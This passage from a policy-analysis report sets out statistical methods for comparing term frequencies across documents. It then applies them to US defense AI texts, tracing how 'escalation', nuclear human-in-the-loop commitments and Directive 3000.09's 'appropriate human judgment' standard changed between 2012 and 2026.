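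Human coding is still necessary. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that even labels that appear highly accurate can bias statistics calculated from them. Researchers can correct for this with a sample coded by people. Suppose a model marks 30% of 600 passages as warnings about conflict. People then code 100 of the 600, chosen at random, and mark 20% as warnings, while the model marked 30% of the same 100. The simplest correction subtracts the ten-point gap from the model's overall figure, which gives 20%, with a margin of error that reflects the small human sample. *Toward Responsible and Epistemically Grounded Multilingual LLMs for Computational Social Science* (2026) describes a more general version by Egami and colleagues. It also reports evidence from Halterman and Keith that models label text noticeably better when given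 detailed codebooks.

### What a count of zero is worth

After coding the documents, the analyst may find that a term in an older document is missing from its successor. The absence is more surprising if the term was common and the new document is long.

Take a term that appeared 0.5 times per 1,000 words in the older text. A 2,400-word memo, slightly longer than Hegseth's, should contain 1.2 uses if nothing has changed. The Poisson distribution is the standard model for events that happen independently at a steady average rate. If λ is the expected number, it gives the chance of seeing none as:

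P(0) = e^(−λ)

With λ at 1.2, a new memo has a 30% chance of lacking the term even if drafting habits haven't changed. For a term that appeared twice per 1,000 words, λ is 4.8 and the chance falls to 0.8%, so its absence would look like strong evidence of a change.

The 30% figure is uncertain because the older rate is only an estimate. A rate of 0.5 per 1,000 words in a 10,000-word document means five uses. A standard 95% interval for a count of five is about 1.6 to 11.7, and across that range the chance of finding zero uses in the new memo falls from about 68% to about 6%.

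The 0.8% is too low for a different reason, which is that repeated uses of a word are not independent. Church and Gale's *Inverse Document Frequency (IDF)* compared two words that each appeared about 1,000 times in 85,432 Associated Press stories from 1989. "Somewhat" was in 979 stories, close to the 1,007 that the Poisson model predicts, but "boycott" was in only 676, well below the predicted 1,003. Reporters who mentioned a boycott tended to be writing about one, so they used the word again. "Escalation" is surely more like "boycott" than "somewhat", because drafters won't use it unless they are writing a paragraph on the subject, and then they may use it four times.

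Even a common word's count can vary widely between documents by the same writer. Jansche's *Parametric Models of Linguistic Count Data* gives the example of two of Alexander Hamilton's *Federalist* papers, essays written in support of the US Constitution. Number 23, at about 1,800 words, has no "his", while Number 72, at about 2,000 words, has 35. The difference comes from the subject matter rather than a change in Hamilton's vocabulary. Number 23 discusses the powers of a federal government in the abstract, and Number 72 discusses how long a president should serve.

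The negative binomial distribution allows for this clustering. It adds a second number, the dispersion κ (kappa), and a smaller κ means more clustering. The chance of a zero becomes:

P(0) = (κ / (κ + λ))^κ

With κ at 0.5, the chance that the 2,400-word memo never uses the rarer term rises from 30% to 54%, and the chance that it never uses the more common term rises from 0.8% to 31%. The table also gives results for two values of κ that Jansche fitted to words in the *Federalist*, 1.17 for "were" in James Madison's papers and 0.15 for "his" in papers by Madison and Hamilton.

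| Model | Chance of zero at 0.5 per 1,000 | Chance of zero at 2 per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson, no clustering | 30% | 0.8% |
| Negative binomial, κ = 1.17 | 44% | 15% |
| Negative binomial, κ = 0.5 | 54% | 31% |
| Negative binomial, κ = 0.15 | 72% | 59% |

The 0.5 is only an illustration. Jansche's values come from passages of eighteenth-century essays and may not suit whole policy documents. Estimating κ for "escalation" would take dozens of comparable defense texts. Even without an exact value, if a term clusters at all strongly, its absence from one short memo is weak evidence that officials have stopped using it.

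A term's absence can still show that the drafters of this memo did not take up the subject. Jansche treats whether a word appears and how often it appears as separate questions. Analysts of policy documents should likewise report the number of documents that contain a term as well as its rate of use, since one long document can account for nearly all the uses in a collection.

### Comparing two rates

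Simple comparisons of word rates can overstate the importance of either very common or very rare words. In *Fightin' Words*, Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008) compared what Republican and Democratic senators said about abortion in 1999 and 2000. When they subtracted one party's rate from the other's, very common words such as "the" and "to" came out as the most partisan, because even proportionally small chance variations in common words produce large absolute differences. When they divided one party's odds by the other's, obscure words ranked highest, and the ratio was infinite if one party never used a word. The odds of a Republican using "April" were 7.4 times those of a Democrat, compared with 5.4 times for "baby" and its variants.

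Their remedy is to add the same imaginary sample of ordinary text to both sides before comparing them. The sample uses each word at its normal background rate, so it pulls both sides toward that rate and stops a handful of uses from producing an enormous score. Statisticians call this an informative Dirichlet prior. For one term in two documents, the log-odds ratio is:

δ = ln[(y₁ + a) / (n₁ + A − y₁ − a)] − ln[(y₂ + a) / (n₂ + A − y₂ − a)]

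Here y₁ and y₂ are the uses of the term in the older and newer documents, and n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of those documents in words. A is the length of the imaginary sample, and a is the number of times the term appears in it. A positive δ means that the older document used the term more. The uncertainty is roughly:

variance ≈ 1 / (y₁ + a) + 1 / (y₂ + a)

Dividing δ by the square root of its variance gives a z-score, and researchers usually take a score above 1.96 or below −1.96 as a sign that the difference is not due to chance alone.

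Suppose the older document has 20 uses in 10,000 words and the newer one has none in 2,400. The background rate is one per 1,000 words and the imaginary sample is 1,000 words long, so a is 1. Then δ is ln(21 / 10,979) − ln(1 / 3,399), or 1.87, which means the odds of meeting the term are about 6.5 times as high in the older text. The variance is 1/21 + 1, or about 1.05, so z is 1.83, just below the usual cut-off even though the term fell from 20 uses to none. With five uses in the older document instead of 20, z would be 0.57.

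The estimated ratio depends on the size the analyst chooses for the imaginary sample. A 5,000-word sample would lower the ratio from 6.5 to about 2.5, although z would hardly change. The analyst should therefore choose the size in advance and report it.

The variance formula also assumes that the real counts are much larger than the imaginary ones, which is false when a real count is zero, so the z-score is only a rough guide. The model treats each word as an independent draw and ignores clustering. Monroe and colleagues designed the method to sort thousands of words across a large body of speeches, and it is better at finding terms worth reading about than at settling an argument over a single word.

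### Many terms and few documents

Clustering can make more familiar tests misleading too. *Significance Testing of Word Frequencies in Corpora* (Lijffijt, Nevalainen and colleagues, 2016) compared men's and women's use of the name "Matilda" in 409 works of British fiction. Male authors used it 56.7 times per million words and female authors 20.2 times. The chi-squared test, which treats every word as independent, put the probability of so large a gap arising by chance below one in 10,000. But all 408 uses by men came from a single book. Tests that treated each book as one observation found no significant difference, with probabilities between 0.19 and 0.78.

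They then split the fiction at random into two groups 500 times, so that any difference between the groups was due to chance. A sound test should give a p-value below 5% in about 5% of such splits, and likewise for other thresholds. The chi-squared test failed to meet this standard for 57.6% of the words they checked. A bootstrap test, which repeatedly resamples whole texts, failed for 3.6%.

*Assessing Keyness using Permutation Tests* (Mildenberger, 2023) describes a way to test whether a difference in word rates between old and new documents could be due to chance. The test keeps each document's word count and number of hits together, randomly reassigns the documents to an "old" or "new" group many times, and counts how often the gap in rates is at least as big as the real one. The method works only if the documents are similar in type and length, which is another reason to match them carefully.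 If a collection mixes types, Mildenberger suggests shuffling within each type.

For the defense texts, that means swapping "old" and "new" within each matched pair. Only three of the main pairs straddle 2025, so there are eight possible arrangements. Even if a term's use fell in all three pairs, chance would produce that result one time in eight, or 12.5%. Passing a 5% test would take at least five pairs, so no term can pass here, however sharply its use has dropped.

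An analyst who tests many terms needs a stricter standard for each one. If 20 independent tests are run at the 5% level and nothing has really changed, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant. The simplest protection, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each probability by the number of tests. With 20 terms, a term would have to fall in all nine matched pairs to pass. Holm's method is slightly less strict because it applies the full correction only to the smallest probability and relaxes it step by step for the rest.

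In the study of AI coders, for example, one result shrank when Wang and Song tested it on data they had held back for confirmation. In the first 300 groups of names, GPT-5.6 Luna rated thinly described job applicants 0.36 points higher for leadership, on a ten-point scale, if they shared a celebrity's name. In the 695 held-back groups, the gap was 0.15 and was no longer significant after Holm's correction.

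With so few documents, it is hard to hold some back for testing, but future documents can be used instead. A researcher could test the claim about human judgment fairly by fixing a list of terms and codes now and applying it to the revised Directive 3000.09 when it comes out.

Some researchers would drop significance tests altogether. *Against statistical significance testing in corpus linguistics* (Koplenig, 2019) challenges the assumptions that let linguists generalize from a collection of texts to a language. The objection is even stronger here because the main defense documents are nearly all the top-level public texts that exist, not a sample. No p-value is needed to show that NSM-25 contains a phrase and NSPM-11 does not. Statistics become relevant only to the further claim that officials' habits have changed, and three pairs of documents are too few to support that claim alone. The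 analysis therefore has to rely mostly on what the passages mean and what duties they impose.

The analyst should publish everything a skeptic would need to redo the work. This means the cleaned texts with the log of changes, the dated list of terms, every match with its surrounding words and assigned codes, the coders' disagreements, and the version of any language model used, with its exact instructions. A reader who thinks that "imperfect alignment" was about offices failing to coordinate can then change that one code and see whether the result changes. US government documents are generally free of copyright, so reposting them is rarely a problem.

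## "Escalation" and "stability": how common they were and where they went

The two main US defense AI texts of 2026 contain no warning about a widening war. The public texts of Hegseth's January strategy memo and Trump's NSPM-11 do not use the words "escalation", "stability" or "miscalculation". The memo uses the verb "escalate" twice, both times to mean referring a matter to someone more senior.

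The words had not been common in AI documents before. "Escalation" appears 35 times in two 2022 Pentagon documents about war and nuclear weapons, but not at all in the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons.

The table gives hand counts, with the rate per 1,000 words in parentheses. The lengths of the 2022 and 2023 texts are estimates.

| Text | Words | "Escalation" | "Strategic stability" | "Miscalculation" | "Unintended engagement" | Main sense |
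|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Defense Strategy (2022) | 10,000 | 16 (1.6) | 5 (0.5) | 1 (0.1) | 0 | A crisis or war growing, often by accident |
| Nuclear Posture Review (2022) | 10,000 | 19 (1.9) | 7 (0.7) | 6 (0.6) | 0 | A conventional war turning nuclear |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | 5,600 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 (2.0) | A weapon hitting the wrong target |
| January 2026 strategy memo | 2,260 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |
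| National Defense Strategy (2026) | no count | at least 1 | at least 1 | no count | no count | Nuclear deterrence and talks with China |
| NSPM-11 (2026) | 2,700 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |

Five texts still need a full count: the 2022 responsible AI pathway, the 2023 adoption strategy, the Political Declaration, NSM-25 with its framework, and the 2025 AI Action Plan. Any conclusion about AI documents under Biden therefore rests mainly on the weapons directive.

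### The 2022 strategy and nuclear review

The Department of Defense's *2022 National Defense Strategy* treats escalation as a problem for the department to manage. Seven of its 16 uses of the term are about things the department will do, such as studying how a crisis might grow and practicing crisis communications with both rivals and allies. Five describe the danger, two are in headings, and two are about rivals' behavior, including Russia's war in Ukraine. Officials thought accidental escalation was especially likely in cyberspace and outer space, partly because countries have no settled understanding of which actions there would provoke a military response.

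AI hardly figures in this discussion. The phrase "artificial intelligence" appears four times in the strategy, and three of those are about developing the technology or hiring people who understand it. The fourth is in a paragraph headed "Complex Escalation Dynamics", which lists counterspace weapons, hypersonic weapons, advanced chemical and biological weapons, and new delivery systems as complicating escalation. Two sentences later, the paragraph mentions AI, quantum science, and biotechnology as fields that could change how wars are fought and disrupt supply chains. Coders could reasonably disagree about whether the heading makes this a warning about AI and escalation.

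The Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* uses "escalation" more often and never mentions AI by name. About a quarter of the 19 uses concern deterring an enemy from escalating on purpose, for instance by threatening nuclear attack to end a losing war on good terms. Most of the others concern escalation as a risk to be managed, including through error or misunderstanding. Officials also wanted to reduce the chance that the United States itself would misread an enemy's intentions or "unknowingly cross" the line at which that enemy would use nuclear weapons. The National Defense Strategy, by contrast, uses "miscalculation" only once, about China's behavior toward Taiwan.

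More than half of the 35 uses are in the nuclear review. That review has no 2026 counterpart, so those uses don't belong in a comparison with the 2026 strategy.

### "Unintended engagement" in the weapons directive

Directive 3000.09 uses its own term for danger, "unintended engagement," which the Department of Defense defines as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, including unacceptable harm to bystanders. The term appears 11 times, a slightly higher rate per 1,000 words than that of "escalation" in the nuclear review. The count is a little inflated because four of the 11 uses come from nearly identical instructions to monitor weapons for changes that call for more testing.

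The definition covers a mistaken attack but not the enemy's response, which could turn a malfunction into a war. One rule addresses that risk without naming it, by requiring a weapon that cannot complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended to stop or get further input from its operator. The directive also exempts autonomous cyber tools, although three months earlier officials had seen cyberspace as one of two areas with a particularly high risk of accidental escalation.

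"Unintended engagements" is the only one of the table's four terms that was clearly established in AI weapons policy before 2025. Its absence from the memo and NSPM-11 is weak evidence of a change in the rules, since the 2023 directive is still the latest public version. The update that Trump ordered will be better evidence. In that order he asked for "deliberate adoption" of systems that respect the chain of command and did not mention unintended engagements. Dropping the term from the revised directive would be a much more serious change than leaving it out of a strategy memo.

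### What the 2026 AI texts have instead

The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), the text of NSPM-11, does include language about failure. Trump required AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". He also defined "AI incident response" as dealing with degraded performance or lost data, whether from malfunctions or enemy attacks. The term never appears outside that definition. It may be left over from a longer draft, or it may be there for the classified annex. The definition concerns systems that stop working properly, not conflicts that escalate.

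The closest NSPM-11 comes to conflict vocabulary is the verb "deconflict", which Trump used to tell agencies to coordinate their dealings with AI companies.

Hegseth's memo does not discuss escalation, although it covers subjects where a warning about it would have been relevant. One of the seven projects he ordered, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. Another is supposed to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". The usual argument about AI and escalation is that faster decisions leave less time to correct mistakes, so the omission is somewhat more significant than it would be in a memo about software unrelated to combat.

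Hegseth's use of "race" in the Department of War text is more revealing than any word missing from it. The word appears five times, once in the phrase "AI arms race". The 2022 nuclear review described arms races as something to "head off" and noted that the leaders of the five recognized nuclear powers had declared an intent "to strengthen stability and prevent an arms race". Hegseth took the AI arms race as given and told program managers to buy modular systems so that they could replace parts quickly and stay ahead. The comparison is imperfect, because the 2022 passages are about nuclear weapons and Biden's officials also wanted a technological edge over China. Still, strategic stability depends partly on rivals not building up arms out of fear of each other, and Hegseth was urging his department to speed up in an arms race.

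### Deterrence as "dynamic pressure"

The word "deterrence" appears once in the memo and not at all in NSPM-11. Hegseth described an intelligence effort called Project Grant as moving deterrence "from static postures and speculation to dynamic pressure with interpretable results". He didn't explain any of these terms.

A static posture is presumably a fixed arrangement of forces, such as troops based in Japan, whose presence deters an enemy. "Speculation" probably refers to guessing whether this deterrence works, since nobody can observe a war that didn't happen. On this reading, Project Grant would use AI to help vary American moves, watch how an adversary reacts and adjust. The public text doesn't specify whether the pressure would come from ship movements, cyber operations, sanctions or something else.

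Project Grant's idea of continuing pressure has a precedent in "campaigning", a concept in the Department of Defense's 2022 strategy. Campaigning meant linking military activities over time to disrupt rivals' plans and make them doubt that they could succeed. Unlike Project Grant, it came with cautions about escalation. The officials who described it wrote that the department would "carefully evaluate and manage escalation risks" while campaigning and must avoid "unknowingly driving competition to aggression".

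This is the clearest case in the counted texts of a similar activity appearing with a warning in 2022 and without one in 2026, but it is only one case. The 2022 document has several pages on campaigning, while the memo gives Project Grant one line in a list, and none of the other six projects has a caveat about escalation either. The memo's classified annex may say more. The project could make escalation less likely if better analysis helped officials recognize when a rival felt cornered. But an adversary may mistake a measured test of its reactions for preparations for an attack, particularly if the pressure keeps changing.

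### Where the words appear in 2026

Hegseth's Pentagon still uses "strategic stability" and "de-escalation" in its most senior public strategy, the 2026 National Defense Strategy. Both terms appear in a passage about China, which Backer (2026) reprints in *Fleshing Out the America First Framework as Peace Through Strength Projections*. In it, the Pentagon promises to open more channels to the Chinese military, mainly to support "strategic stability with Beijing" and "deconfliction and de-escalation". CSIS's *What Does the Trump Administration’s New National Defense Strategy Say About China?* describes this as one of the first practical steps on China in the document. The 2022 strategy contained a similar promise to keep lines of communication open.

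The 2026 strategy also mentions "deterrence and escalation management" in its short passage on nuclear forces. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a think tank that specializes in nuclear deterrence, complains that the subject gets only "a handful of sentences". It also points out that the strategy never mentions nuclear proliferation.

Those sentences matter more than they would have in 2022 because no nuclear review accompanies them. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the Pentagon has no plans to produce one. When the United States told the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) that it routinely publishes its nuclear policies, the most recent examples it gave were the National Defense Strategy and the White House's National Security Strategy.

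Detailed thinking about nuclear escalation continues, but the public won't see much of the wording. The Arms Control Association (2026) reported in August that the Pentagon planned to revise its guidance on using nuclear weapons to put more emphasis on tactical weapons and limited strikes. Such guidance is largely secret, but a policy statement reprinted in *Documentation 6.2* (2026) gives a sense of the reasoning. It calls for nuclear forces that give the president "credible options to manage escalation" and for deterring China "from escalating to the nuclear level".

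"Escalation" in that statement mostly means an enemy's deliberate choice, which American forces must deter or answer. The 2022 review also used the word this way, alongside a longer discussion of accidents and misreadings. The deliberate sense is more prominent in the available 2026 passages, and the main exception is the promise to talk to Beijing. There are too few passages to establish a trend.

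Some uses have nothing to do with caution or threats. In a speech published by the Department of War, Under Secretary Elbridge Colby said Americans had assumed they possessed "escalation dominance" after the Cold War, meaning the ability to outmatch an enemy at every level of fighting. Counting every use of "escalation" as risk vocabulary would wrongly include this one.

### Was there a disappearance?

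"Disappearance" overstates the change because, in the texts counted so far, "escalation" and "strategic stability" were terms from general defense strategy and nuclear policy. The weapons directive already lacked them in 2023, and the 2026 defense strategy still uses them. Hegseth and Trump issued two major AI texts without them, but it would be wrong to say that either man removed them from AI policy, since they had not been common there.

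The result depends heavily on the choice of baseline. At the 2022 defense strategy's rate, NSPM-11 would contain about four uses of "escalation". The chance of finding none would be around 1% under the simple Poisson model, or about a third if the word clusters heavily (with κ at 0.5). The word's absence may at least partly reflect a difference in subject, since the 2022 strategy covers every kind of conflict the military might face, while NSPM-11 is largely about buying, securing and governing software.

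The weapons directive is closer in subject, and its 5,600 words do not contain the word. That absence is compatible with a true rate of up to roughly 0.5 uses per 1,000 words. Even at that rate, NSPM-11 would lack the word by chance about a quarter of the time.

NSM-25's count is the most likely to change this conclusion. If NSM-25 uses "escalation" in the conflict sense twice, a successor the length of NSPM-11 would have no uses about 60% of the time under the Poisson model, so the difference would be weak evidence of a change. With ten uses, the figure would fall to about 8%. That would be good evidence that the term had disappeared if the ten uses were spread across several sections, but if they were all in a single passage on nuclear weapons, it would show only that Trump had dropped that passage.

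The larger loss is in nuclear policy. In 2022, the United States published about 10,000 words on how it thought about nuclear risk, including its own capacity for error. The 2026 defense strategy has only a few sentences on the subject. Critics of the AI texts have mostly overlooked this change, perhaps because the absence of a review attracts less attention than a memo containing the phrase "Speed Wins".

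### Human control over nuclear use

The promise that people, not machines, will control decisions to use nuclear weapons has survived the change of administration, although one of the rules behind it has not. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* notes that a congressionally created commission on AI recommended such a commitment in 2021, along with talks with Russia and China about AI's effects on crisis stability.

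The Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 promises to keep a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to begin or end nuclear use. The United States had made this promise jointly with Britain and France in August, in a paper for that year's NPT review conference. In the review, it appears in the section on escalation and miscalculation, after a discussion of accidental and unauthorized launches. It is the review's most important sentence about AI, but a search for "artificial intelligence" would miss it because it never mentions AI.

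The wording has moved in and out of documents since then. The State Department included the nuclear commitment in the Political Declaration of February 2023, then left it out of the revised version that November. The Biden administration kept the policy even though it dropped the wording. In October 2024, NSM-25's framework barred national security agencies from using AI to take humans out of decisions about nuclear use, and the following month Biden and Xi affirmed human control over those decisions.

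In section 1638 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025, Congress also made it US policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" to carry out the president's decisions on nuclear use. The Trump administration repeated the promise in its May 2026 report to the NPT conference, saying it would keep a human in the loop "in all cases".

| Date | Statement | What humans must control | Standing in December 2026 |
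|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | US, British and French paper | Informing and executing decisions | Political commitment; France cited it again in 2026 |
| October 2022 | Nuclear Posture Review | Informing and executing decisions | No later review has replaced it |
| September 2024 | Seoul blueprint | Informing and executing decisions | Political commitment; the US did not sign the next summit's declaration |
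| October 2024 | NSM-25 framework | Informing and executing decisions | Rescinded in June 2026 |
| November 2024 | Biden–Xi statement | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Political commitment, not a treaty |
| December 2024 | Defense authorization act, section 1638 | Executing the president's decisions | Law |
| May 2026 | Trump administration's NPT report | Informing and executing decisions | Current policy |

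"Informing" is the broadest and most important word in these statements. A president who orders a launch may be relying on a warning that software produced from satellite and radar data. The 2022 review and the 2026 report both promise human involvement at that earlier stage. The Biden–Xi statement covers only the decision, and the passage from the 2024 law covers only what happens after it, so a system that generated a false warning could satisfy both if it left the final order to the president.

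The 2026 report also leaves out the phrase "all actions critical to". Read literally, the new version is broader because it no longer limits the promise to critical actions, but the phrase was probably cut to shorten the sentence. The United States has not publicly explained how much of the work software may do before a human stops being "in the loop". The Arms Control Association found in July 2026 that the nuclear powers had no agreed definitions or limits for AI in nuclear operations and were not holding talks on how to enforce the principle. The United States, Russia and China have since held their first three-way summit, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

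The only clear loss is the framework's prohibition. Trump did not single it out when he rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance", and his administration had reaffirmed the principle at the NPT conference a month earlier, so it would be wrong to infer that he wanted machines to control nuclear weapons. But the framework was a direct instruction to agencies about what they could do with AI, and the surviving texts are not. Section 1638 is a law, but it is a statement of policy that uses the word "should", and the NPT report is a promise to other governments. Trump could restore a direct prohibition in the new policy on governing AI in national security systems.

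## "Appropriate human judgment": the phrase and the directive that carries it

The United States promises to keep a human in the loop for nuclear weapons, but Directive 3000.09, which covers autonomy in weapons generally, contains no such promise. Neither the 2012 edition nor the 2023 edition contains the words "in the loop", although a defense official told NOTUS in June 2026 that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities".

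A human is usually said to be "in the loop" if a weapon can attack only targets that a person has chosen or approved, and "on the loop" if the weapon can attack by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The directive has its own, similar categories. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects its own targets, but an operator can step in. The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon also includes weapons that nobody can stop after activation. The Pentagon is allowed to build and use all of these, so the official's statement is accurate only for semi-autonomous weapons. Perhaps the official meant only that a person always decides to activate the weapon, which is true but is also true of land mines, since a person decides to lay them.

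### What the standard requires

The human judgment standard is a design rule. The Department of Defense says weapons "will be designed to allow commanders and operators to exercise" appropriate levels of judgment. This requires the people who build a weapon to make human judgment possible, but it doesn't require an operator to exercise it at any particular moment. Operators have a separate duty to use these weapons "with appropriate care" and in line with the law of war, treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement.

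Designers must provide controls that trained operators can readily understand, feedback on what the system is doing, and clear procedures for turning its functions on and off. The relevant staff must be able to audit and explain the technology and the data behind it. The military services must certify that operators are trained to exercise appropriate judgment. Commanders may use a weapon only in ways that fit its design, testing and approval. For example, a commander given a supervised system for shooting down missiles cannot adapt it to attack people without new approval.

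Most autonomous weapons need that approval twice, once before formal development and once before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. Each review has seven tests. In the first review, the officials verify that the design gives commanders and operators what they need to exercise judgment. In the second, they verify that the weapon, the training and the doctrine have been shown to allow commanders and operators to exercise that judgment.

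Four groups of weapons skip this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, and that fire only at equipment
- supervised systems that defend uncrewed vehicles and ships, again firing only at equipment
- autonomous systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some kinds of electronic attack

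Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 edition of the directive, told reporters that it does not cover the science and technology phase, which Breaking Defense described as including lab work and field experiments. He also said that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). An autonomous weapon meant to hunt people could be approved if it passed both reviews.

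### What "appropriate" leaves open

The directive sets no minimum level of human judgment and no scale for measuring it. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, complains that neither edition makes clear what an appropriate level is or who decides. In practice, the senior reviewers presumably decide separately for each weapon that reaches them.

There is a reasonable case for this vagueness. A ship's crew facing a volley of missiles may have seconds to respond, while officers planning a strike on a building may have days, so no fixed rule would suit both. But the vagueness also means that an outsider can hardly ever show that a weapon violates the standard.

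The 2023 edition hints at when the judgment may take place. In the first review, reviewers consider whether people can exercise it "in the envisioned planning and employment processes for the weapon". That suggests a commander could satisfy the standard well before the weapon strikes. For example, a commander might send drones to destroy any enemy tank in an empty stretch of desert for the next two hours. Someone would have judged that the area holds no civilians, that tanks are lawful targets and that two hours is a safe limit, but nobody would approve each strike. The directive allows this if the reviewers approve it.

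Under a definition added in 2023, an attack on any tank of a given type would count as autonomous, because a type of tank is not a specific target group. An operator who picks out "a particular formation of enemy tanks" has selected a specific target group, so the weapon that attacks it is semi-autonomous. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, calls this the most significant clarification in the new edition, since it settles which weapons count as autonomous. Paul Scharre led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, so he knows where its readers got confused, but he is not a detached judge of its design.

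### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The directive's central sentence barely changed. A light revision in May 2017, labeled "Change 1" in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), left it in place, and in 2023 "shall be designed" became "will be designed". Scharre notes that the phrase about human judgment had been a centerpiece of the American position in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, and that changing it would have been "very significant".

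Human Rights Watch objected to the change from "shall" to "will", arguing that "shall" signals a legal obligation and "will" only a prediction. At a briefing for civil society groups, a Pentagon official answered that the change was unintentional and followed the department's style guide, which tells writers not to use "shall". The official is probably right, since the Department of Defense had already mixed the two verbs in 2012, writing that systems "will go through rigorous" testing a few lines below the first "shall". An analyst who used "shall" as a marker of duty would record a sharp drop in obligations in every directive that followed the style guide.

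The frequency of the word "human" is almost as misleading. By hand count, the word appears 27 times in the 2012 edition and 12 times in the 2023 edition. Most of the drop comes from shortening "human operator" to "operator", which both glossaries define as a person. Over the same period, "appropriate levels of human judgment" went from four uses to five because the 2023 edition added it to the military services' design duties.

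The table sets out the main changes of substance.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| What testing must achieve | "Ensure" that the weapon works as expected | "Provide sufficient confidence" that it does | Looser |
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, area and other constraints | Tighter |
| People and objects near the target | No separate test | Reviewers check that the design accounts for "risks to non-targets" | Tighter |
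| Changes to an approved weapon | No explicit rule on a second review | New review if the weapon is substantially different | Tighter |
| Monitoring after fielding | Tests after changes to the system | Also monitoring for changes in the environment, data and use | Tighter |
| Defensive systems exempt from review | Local defense of crewed bases and platforms | Also networked defense, and defense of uncrewed vehicles | Looser |
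| Lost communications | Weapons on uncrewed platforms must not start choosing targets | No equivalent rule | Unclear |
| Urgent waivers | Three officials ask together; legal review stays | Any one of four officials can ask; no exception for legal review | Looser on paper |

Scharre and Human Rights Watch both consider "sufficient confidence" weaker than the wording it replaced. Human Rights Watch reports that the phrase appears six times in the new edition and never in the old one. The new wording may be more accurate, because nobody can ensure how complex software will behave in combat. But it also gives a reviewer who wants to approve a doubtful weapon more room to do so.

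Scharre and Human Rights Watch read some other edits differently, or at least stress different things, and both could be right. Scharre welcomes the limits on area because he thinks they bar the Pentagon from fielding autonomous weapons "unbounded in time and geography". Human Rights Watch also considers the limits an improvement, but worries that more detailed procedures will speed the development of autonomous weapons.

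Human Rights Watch and the Pentagon disagree most sharply over the definition of "unintended engagement". The 2012 directive defined it as the use of force "resulting in damage to" people or objects that operators did not intend to target. The 2023 directive changed this to force "against" such people or objects. Human Rights Watch thinks the new wording leaves out unintended harm from an attack on the right target, such as damage to civilian infrastructure that later hurts civilians. The official at the briefing said the change was meant to broaden the term to cover anything the weapon wrongly targets. The new wording is broader in one respect, because a shot at the wrong target now counts even if it misses. Human Rights Watch's concern also seems overstated, since both definitions include unacceptable levels of collateral damage.

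The phrase "loss of control" appears 11 times in the 2012 edition and never in the 2023 edition. The official told the briefing that the drafters removed "control" for "technical accuracy" and because people kept asking how it differed from "judgment". Human Rights Watch prefers "control" because it covers both the mental decision and the physical ability to act on it. It also points out that American diplomats had repeatedly objected to the word in international meetings.

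The 2023 edition partly replaces the old phrase with eight references to interference by "unauthorized parties", which covers hackers and enemies who take over a weapon. But eight of the old phrase's 11 uses did not mention unauthorized parties, so they could also have covered a weapon that its own side could no longer control. The newer text covers malfunctions under "failure" and defines minimizing failure as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels". Under that definition, a runaway weapon that never attacked the wrong target would not be a failure that needed minimizing. The official's explanation doesn't address this narrow gap.

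Scharre and Human Rights Watch did not comment on two deletions. One was the 2012 edition's rule that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not start choosing their own targets if they lose contact with their operators. Under the 2023 edition, a drone that starts picking targets when an enemy jams its radio link has an autonomous mode, so it needs senior review. It may have needed that review before, too, because the old rule was part of the list of exemptions, and a drone that broke it would not have been exempt. The result may therefore be much the same, but designers no longer have an explicit instruction about lost links.

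The other deletion concerns waivers. Both editions let the deputy secretary waive senior review in cases of urgent military need, but the 2023 text drops the 2012 exception for legal review. The services must still conduct legal reviews of the weapons they acquire, because a separate paragraph requires them and the 2023 waiver covers only the review section and one related paragraph. Scharre focuses on the change from "and" to "or" in the list of officials who may request a waiver, which means that they no longer all have to agree.

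Officials considered the 2023 edition a modest update, and even Human Rights Watch agreed. The Department of War quoted one official as calling it "a clarification, not a major change". Yet that edition, issued under Biden, cut uses of the word "human" by more than half and removed "loss of control". Changes of that size in the next edition would therefore not by themselves show that Trump's officials had rewritten the rules.

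### "Chain of command" in NSPM-11

Trump's NSPM-11 does not contain the phrase "human judgment". The White House text contains the word "human" once, in a complaint that America's competitors use AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties".

That sentence is about other countries and imposes no duty on Americans. A hurried analyst who found it by searching for "appropriate human" could wrongly report that the Pentagon's standard had survived in slightly different words. It is some evidence of attitude, because criticizing rivals for neglecting human oversight makes little sense unless oversight is a good thing. Members of Congress could fairly quote it back to the administration.

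Trump's memorandum doesn't use the phrase "human judgment", but that omission isn't a repeal. In the memorandum, he ordered an update to the directive, which uses the phrase five times. He neither endorsed the phrase nor told Hegseth to remove it.

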